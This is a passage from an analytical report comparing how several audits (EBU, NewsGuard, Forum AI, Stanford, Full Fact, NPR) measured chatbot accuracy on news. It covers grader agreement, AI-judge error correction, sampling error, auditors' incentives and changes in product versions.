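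The data can't separate the effect of language from the effect of who did the grading, because each group graded only its own answers and the graders changed whenever the language did. The EBU could partly separate the two by comparing groups that share a language (four worked in English, three in French, three in German and two in Dutch). A better test would be for the BBC, CBC, Deutsche Welle and NPR to grade some of each other's answers without knowing who had collected them.

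### What the EBU's quality check could miss

The EBU hid the chatbots' names from the graders, but a journalist who used these products could probably have guessed some of the names from the answers. ARD wrote that Gemini's changing formats "stood out the most", and several broadcasters noticed that Copilot's answers were short. One Copilot answer linked only to a search page on Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

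The project teams reviewed the significant issues by comparing similar cases and consulting the original grader where necessary. This works well for removing unfounded complaints but much less well for finding faults that a grader overlooked. Deutsche Welle's staff wrote that ChatGPT's long answers were convincing on a first reading and that the factual errors appeared only on "digging deeper". If journalists missed one in ten of the answers with a significant issue, the true rate would be 50%, not 45%.

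The check would also miss a significant inaccuracy that a grader had marked as minor. If a tenth of the 840 answers graded as having only minor inaccuracies should have been graded as having significant ones, the rate of significant inaccuracy would rise from 17% to 20%.

The review also could not do much about a strict or lenient newsroom, because the reviewers worked for the same broadcaster as the graders. The central team checked the data again, but each broadcaster remained responsible for the quality of its own data.

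### How often fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers give some idea of how much disagreement to expect. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, three fact-checkers rated the same set of articles. All three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, only two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on the other 8.7%. Kappa was 0.38, which the researchers describe as only "fair" agreement.

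Agreement looks much higher when the question is whether a claim is true. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared the verdicts of the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 matching claims and found that the two sites gave the same rating to 69.6% of them. Of the 228 claims with different ratings, 98 differed because the sites use different scales, and 59 because they had focused on different aspects. Snopes gave a "False" rating to a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise, while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. After adjusting for such differences, Lee and colleagues found one real contradiction.

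This high agreement may partly reflect which claims fact-checkers choose. Only about 6% of Snopes's claims had a match at PolitiFact, and both sites may prefer claims they can settle. An earlier study that Lee and colleagues cite found that fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in between.

The EBU's graders had to judge how serious a fault was, which is harder than checking for a particular false claim, as NewsGuard's analysts mostly do. Two NewsGuard analysts should therefore agree more often than two EBU journalists, although NewsGuard has not published a figure that would confirm this.

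More graders per answer would help. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* used six professional fact-checkers to rate articles within a day of publication, before any fact-checking site had covered them. None of the fact-checkers worked for a publication in the study, each was paid $10 per article, and the most common rating became the verdict. Six graders per answer would have meant more than 16,000 gradings for the EBU, but even a second grader for a few hundred answers would have given a measure of agreement.

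### AI judges and the errors they add

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers by one standard, which removes differences in how newsrooms grade. Whether that standard is right depends on how the auditor calibrated the judge.

Forum AI's experts tested the criteria on real chatbot answers, and the firm revised them where experts applying them in good faith disagreed. It then calibrated its judges on the experts' reasoning as well as their verdicts. It acknowledges that on contested questions a judge's verdict may be only one of several defensible positions.

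The resulting 86% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how common each fault was. About 15% of the answers cited a state-controlled outlet, so a judge that never flagged such a citation would still agree about 85% of the time with experts who caught every one. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If judges and experts each failed 30% of answers, 86% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.67, and if each failed 15%, to about 0.45. Forum AI's announcement gives one figure for all three of its criteria.

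A judge's errors also shift the rate that an audit reports. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard formula:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. Suppose both are 86% and 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error. The judge will catch 86 of the 100 faulty answers and wrongly flag 126 of the 900 sound ones. The audit will report 212 failures, or about 21%, though the true rate is 10%.

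This is an illustration, not an estimate of Forum AI's error. Forum AI's own results show that its judges do better than this on sound answers. A judge with a specificity of 86% would fail about 14% of a perfect chatbot's answers, but Forum AI's judges found factual errors in only about 9% of ChatGPT's, so they wrongly flagged at most about 9% of its sound answers. If the same limit held for the other chatbots, the true error rate across all answers would be at least 23%, compared with the reported 30%. The limit might not hold for chatbots that write longer answers, because a judge has more chances to make a mistake.

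When an audit counts an answer as an error if it fails any of several criteria, false alarms on each criterion add up. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of faultless answers on each of three criteria, independently, the audit would count about 14% of them as errors (1 − 0.95³).

An auditor that knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards to the true rate. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) is

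true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which turns the 21.2% in the example back into 10%. The auditor has to estimate both quantities from answers that people have also graded, and the paper gives a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. Forum AI already has expert grades for some answers, so it could publish corrected rates.

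The Stanford team used three AI models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, to judge open answers, and all three gave the same verdict on 805 of 850. They agreed far more often than the fact-checkers did, but their task was much easier, because they only had to decide whether an answer meant the same as a known correct one. When the team asked three AI models to sort errors by cause, all three agreed on barely half of them.

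Judges can also agree on a wrong grade. These three AI judges came from companies whose chatbots the team was testing, and Gemini 3 Pro graded some of its own answers. Favouritism seems to have had little effect, since the drop in each chatbot's score when it had no answer options varied by no more than four points between judges. Suzgun and colleagues put the uncertainty from disagreement between the judges at two to three points, but they acknowledge that agreement between AI judges does not replace validation by people, and they plan to have humans grade a small sample.

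The program that scored the multiple-choice questions was completely consistent but very literal. One chatbot correctly stated that a threshold was ₹10 crore (100 million rupees), then picked the wrong letter and got no credit. Without the 137 answers that failed only because of their formatting, the Stanford error rate would fall from 11.9% to 10.8%.

### Thirty answers per chatbot

Forum AI graded more than 3,000 answers from each chatbot, so its sampling error is only a percentage point or two, and its judges' mistakes matter far more. In NewsGuard's audits, sampling error is the bigger problem. NewsGuard's rule leaves its analysts less room for error, but each chatbot gets only 30 prompts, so a single answer moves its score by 3.3 points.

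In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in three of its 30 answers, and ChatGPT did so in 12 of 30. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for their error rates would be about 3% to 26% for Claude and 25% to 58% for ChatGPT. Claude probably did better, but a difference of two or three answers between chatbots would be weak evidence that one was more accurate.

However, the answers are not independent. Each claim has three answers, and a chatbot that finds a fake news site when it looks up a rumour will probably find it again when the user rewords the question. A standard adjustment divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per claim and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, which is only a guess, the 30 answers carry as much information as 15 independent ones, and the margin of error for a chatbot with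 a rate of 35% would grow from about 17 points to about 24.

Every chatbot in an edition is tested on the same ten claims, so each claim accounts for a tenth of the answers no matter how many chatbots are tested. Replacing a claim that every chatbot rejects with one that every chatbot repeats would raise the headline rate by ten percentage points. Comparisons between chatbots in the same edition are safer than comparisons between months, because the claims are the same.

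NewsGuard (2025) said it began naming chatbots after a year of audits had given it enough data on each company. Pooling the results would be a good use of that data. Ten editions would give 300 answers covering 100 claims per chatbot, although the chatbots would have changed over that time.

### What the auditors stand to gain

The EBU, NewsGuard and Forum AI could benefit from finding high error rates. The EBU's members compete with chatbots for audiences, and its report cites the Financial Times's loss of 25% to 30% of its traffic from search. The broadcasters want AI companies to link to their work more prominently, and the BBC has threatened legal action against companies, including Perplexity, that collect its articles without permission.

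The EBU's method limits how far these interests could affect the result. The questions came from real searches, and graders did not penalize a chatbot for ignoring the broadcaster's work. The EBU also published its raw counts, and its foreword puts the improvement in the BBC's results first among the findings. A broadcaster's own journalists also know what their outlet reported, so they can quickly spot a false attribution.

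NewsGuard offers AI developers red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. NewsGuard claims this service cuts failures by two-thirds or more, so a high failure rate in its public audits helps advertise it. Its safeguards include analysts with journalism training, and it provides prompts to researchers who ask. A biased auditor could raise the rate more easily by choosing harder rumours than by misgrading answers. There is no sign that NewsGuard does this, and its rate fell to 20% only a month before the 35% that made headlines.

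The companies Forum AI grades are also potential customers. It describes its experts' judgements as a training signal that can improve AI models, and a third-party summary, *Forum AI Scales Elite Experts for LLM Evaluation*, lists certifications, AI judges and training data among its services. This could bias the results in either direction, since a bad grade shows a company why it needs help but may also annoy a customer. Forum AI argues that its experts, who are never anonymous, have public reputations to protect. That is a reasonable safeguard for the standard the experts set, but it applies less directly to the AI judges that grade most of the answers.

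The Stanford team's commercial interests are less obvious. Two of its eight authors list an affiliation with Together AI, a company that made none of the chatbots in the audit. The team has released its code, data and chatbot answers, so anyone who distrusts its scoring can redo it.

### Errors in news written by people

The EBU describes newsrooms' errors as occasional, but none of these auditors graded journalists' work by the rules they used for chatbots. Research on newspapers suggests that errors are common, at least when the people in a story check it for accuracy.

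Researchers have asked people cited in news articles to check them for errors since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley sent out 1,000 newspaper articles and found that 46% contained errors. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compared later results from three countries. Sources found at least one factual error in 48% of American stories, 60% of Swiss ones and 52% of Italian ones, though only 15% of the Italian sources replied. Misquotations and inaccurate headlines were the most common errors.

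By coincidence, the EBU's journalists also found factual inaccuracies of some size in 48% of chatbot answers. This does not mean that chatbots are as accurate as newspapers. A person in a story will notice a wrong job title or misspelled name that an outside grader would miss. The newspaper stories were original reporting, often on local matters, while the chatbots were answering popular questions that plenty of published work already covered. The American data are also about 20 years old.

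The newspaper studies ran into the same problems as the chatbot audits. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl report that the American error rate rose to 61% when researchers included subjective errors, meaning information that sources considered misleading even if it was factually correct. Reporters often insisted that stories their sources had faulted were accurate, and one researcher concluded that much of what people perceive as error is a difference of opinion. Sources were also more lenient with reporters they knew. Some researchers proposed comparing stories with official records chosen in advance, much as the Stanford team uses an answer key. But Porlezza and colleagues point out that there may be no such record for most of the information in a news story.

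Most newspaper errors were probably minor. In a 2009 Irish study, only 3.4% of the sources who replied rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. But newspapers rarely corrected their mistakes. Slate reported that in the American study, sources found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the papers published corrections for 23 of those stories. This weakens the EBU's argument that newsrooms have robust processes for correcting errors, although a newspaper can't correct a mistake that nobody reports to it.

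The EBU could get a baseline by asking journalists to write short answers to its 30 questions and mixing these, unlabelled, with the chatbots' answers. If all 23 groups graded translations of the same human answers, the results would also show which groups graded more strictly.

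## Which products were tested, and when

The auditors may have tested substantially different chatbots, although all these comparisons assume they were roughly the same. The audits ran from December 2024 to October 2026, and in that time the AI companies replaced most of their models at least once. If chatbots improved quickly, error rates of 51% in one year and 12% in the next could both be right, and the auditors' methods would explain less of the difference.

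### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC's tests come closest to a repeated measurement, because NewsGuard picks new claims for every edition. BBC journalists graded the same four chatbots in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025, as part of the EBU audit. The EBU compared 362 answers from the first round with 237 from the second.

| Answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
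|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy, all four chatbots | 31% | 25% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 46% | 25% |
| Context, all four chatbots | 22% | 13% |
| Context, Gemini | 36% | 5% |
| Sourcing, Copilot | 27% | 10% |

The 14-point fall in the first row has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The six-point fall in serious factual errors has a margin of about seven, so the four chatbots together may have made such errors about as often in 2025 as in 2024.

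Some of the improvement was in links. In the first round, 25 answers (about 7%), most of them from Gemini, lacked a direct link to a source. In the second round, only one did (less than 0.5%). If those answers had no other significant fault, better linking would account for six or seven of the 14 points.

The BBC also changed products between rounds. It first tested paid versions of three chatbots (ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro) and the standard version of Gemini, then the free versions of all four. Companies usually keep their stronger models for paying customers, so the switch may have hidden some improvement. But paid versions are not always more accurate. In the Tow Center test that Columbia Journalism Review published, the free version of Perplexity had the lowest error rate of the eight products, which included Perplexity Pro.

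ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve. Gemini improved most, even though it had stopped declining questions. It gave 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the second. This is some evidence that the gains came from better products. If the second set of questions had simply been easier, ChatGPT and Perplexity should have improved too, unless the move to free versions cancelled out the effect. The BBC's second round had about 60 answers per chatbot, which is too few to determine why the results changed.

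Accuracy has improved over a longer period. Suzgun and colleagues note that the best search-equipped systems scored about 60% on the RealTime QA news quiz when it began in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, while the best chatbots in their own audit scored about 95%. They say the comparison shows only the direction of change, since the questions differ. Forum AI describes the trend as encouraging but gives no earlier rates. The States United Democracy Center, an American group that works on elections, studied nearly 1,000 election-related chatbot answers from fall 2025 and winter 2026. It reported improvements, but the chatbots still sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

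Improvement in the chatbots can't explain why audits from the same few weeks found different error rates, though. NewsGuard found a rate of over 28% in January 2026, and the Stanford team found 12% in February.

### Free or paid, app or API

In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) published the 39 major errors it had found in chatbots' answers about rumours, and Google and OpenAI replied that it had tested the wrong products. Full Fact had queried three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their APIs. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a developer channel that few people use. It said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. OpenAI objected that the API is not the typical ChatGPT experience and that Full Fact had pasted in links to social media posts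 instead of the images or videos themselves.

OpenAI's second point is good, because a chatbot that can't open a post may have to guess what is in the picture. Google's retest is weaker evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles debunking the claims were online. Full Fact had already seen chatbots correct themselves by citing those articles, so a right answer in August doesn't show that the website would have been right on the day the rumour appeared.

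The age of the models doesn't explain much either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, accounted for nine of the 39 errors, compared with 12 for 2.5 Flash and 11 for 2.5 Pro. That is a little better, although Full Fact doesn't say how many questions each model answered.

Full Fact tested through the API because it could not tell which versions people were using in the apps. Other auditors solved this problem differently or left it unresolved.

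| Audit | When tested | How the auditor reached the chatbots | Versions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, first round | December 2024 | Mostly paid products | GPT-4o |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Free products on default settings, 18 countries | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | API, from servers in the US | All six |
| Full Fact, rumours | Five months from February 2026 | API | Three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 |
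| NewsGuard | May 2026 | Not on the public page | ChatGPT-5.2 |
| Forum AI | Several months to May 2026 | Not in the announcement | GPT-5.5, in passing |
| NPR | July 2026 | Researchers entered each question by hand | None |

Of these differences, web search matters most. Turning it off lowered the accuracy of the chatbots in the Stanford audit by 31 to 46 points, more than any other change of product that an auditor has measured. The French newspaper Les Echos reported that Mistral's chatbot had repeated false information about France and the Macrons 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. According to Euronews, Mistral attributed the problems to the difference between assistants that are connected to web search and those that are not. All the main audits from 2025 onwards mostly or entirely tested chatbots that could search, so search probably explains little of the spread among those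 audits. It matters more for comparisons with audits from 2024.

The choice of model can also make a large difference to the score. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o mini by 16 points on the Stanford questions. But a company's larger or more expensive model does not always do better. Gemini 3 Flash scored two points higher than the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

Nobody has measured how a chatbot's consumer app affects its answers to news questions. The app adds the company's standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation. Suzgun and colleagues found that, of the companies behind the five leading models they tested, only xAI and Anthropic publish their system prompts in a form that researchers can quote. An auditor could measure the effect by asking the same 100 questions through the app and the API on the same day.

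The language of a request sometimes matters. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English. Where the request comes from probably matters less, since it can explain little of the Hindi gap in the Stanford audit.

Companies can also change the search index, the ranking of pages or the safety filters behind a model without changing its version number. Such changes seem to have made little difference over two weeks in the Stanford audit, where the accuracy of the top three chatbots varied by only one or two points from day to day. They could matter much more over several months. Companies may also fix the specific questions that an auditor finds their products failing. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had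 updated some of its responses. An auditor who reused those questions would see an improvement that other users might never notice.

### Rankings that reverse

Different chatbots do best in different audits. If the quality of the chatbots determined the error rates, the same ones should do best in most audits. The table gives the rates for chatbots from the three companies that most audits cover. The August 2025 figures come from The Decoder's account of NewsGuard's report. A dash means that the audit did not include the chatbot.

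| Audit and measure | Tested | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, any significant issue | May–June 2025 | 36% | – | 76% |
| EBU, significant factual inaccuracy | May–June 2025 | 20% | – | 14% |
| NewsGuard, repeated a false claim | August 2025 | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, wrong option | February 2026 | 15% | 10% | 4% (Flash), 6% (Pro) |
| Forum AI, at least one factual error | Months to May 2026 | 9% | 41% | 25% |

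Gemini was the worst chatbot in the EBU audit and the best in Stanford's. ChatGPT was the most accurate in Forum AI's audit, but GPT-5 came last of the five leading models in Stanford's. Claude had the lowest error rate in NewsGuard's audit, but four in ten of its answers in Forum AI's audit contained an error. Grok came second in Stanford's audit, with 5% of its answers wrong, and last in Forum AI's, with 43% wrong.

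Most of the Gemini reversal disappears when sourcing is excluded, even though the EBU tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Stanford team tested Gemini 3 some eight months later. The EBU's 76% mostly reflected sourcing problems. On factual accuracy alone, Gemini did best in the EBU's 2025 audit and ChatGPT did worst. NewsGuard also found Gemini more accurate than ChatGPT that summer, as did the Stanford team the following February, although the three audits used very different methods.

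Claude's error rate could also have risen to 41% without the product being worse. In the Stanford audit, Claude missed 9.6% of the single facts it was asked for. If Forum AI's questions were about as hard and each of Claude's answers contained five checkable facts, about 40% of the answers would contain an error (1 − 0.904⁵). Grok would need about 11 facts per answer to go from 5% to 43%, which is a lot but possible in a long reply about the economy.

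This arithmetic doesn't work for ChatGPT, because a chatbot that gets 15% of facts wrong can't have an error in only 9% of its answers if every answer contains at least one fact of the same difficulty. Something else must have changed. Forum AI's questions may have been easier for ChatGPT, which would mean that Claude's and Grok's answers were longer than this estimate assumes, or the AI judges may have missed more of ChatGPT's mistakes. A change in the product is also a plausible explanation. The Stanford team tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, while Forum AI mentions GPT-5.5 in its announcement. Of the reversals, this one is the most likely to reflect a real improvement, but no one can be sure unless Forum AI publishes which versions it tested and when.

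The public pages for NewsGuard's 2026 editions give no scores for individual chatbots, so they don't help settle this. The May page also lists ChatGPT-5.2, the same version as in January, although Forum AI was already citing GPT-5.5 in May.

Auditors who ask similar questions tend to get similar results. NPR reports that NewsGuard and Morgan Wack's team tested some of the same models as the July experiment, on similar claims, and found a similar range of failure rates. This suggests that small differences between versions did not drive the results.

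### Audits of the newest products

The leading models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) do not appear in any of these audits. The published error rates are for their predecessors, some of them several generations older.

The most recent data come from October 2026. The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's report on the study, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

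The researchers in this audit concluded that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Assuming all seven products answered the same number of questions, leaving out Claude and Copilot would have cut the overall rate from 13.9% to about 8%. An auditor can nearly halve or double a headline rate by choosing which chatbots to include. ChatGPT also beat Claude by a wide margin in Forum AI's audit, which makes it more likely that OpenAI's lead on American civic questions is real.

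NewsGuard found another large difference between products in August 2026, when it tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. According to the trade site Mediaweek, they failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time. In the July audit, 11 mostly Western chatbots had given false information on similar claims 20% to 35% of the time. The August figure also counts refusals, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

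The October audit may have tested one or more of the newest models, because companies often change the default model in their apps with little notice. Bot Mutiny's summary gives only product names, such as "Claude" and "Google AI Mode", so a reader can't tell which version of Claude got the Michigan deadlines wrong.
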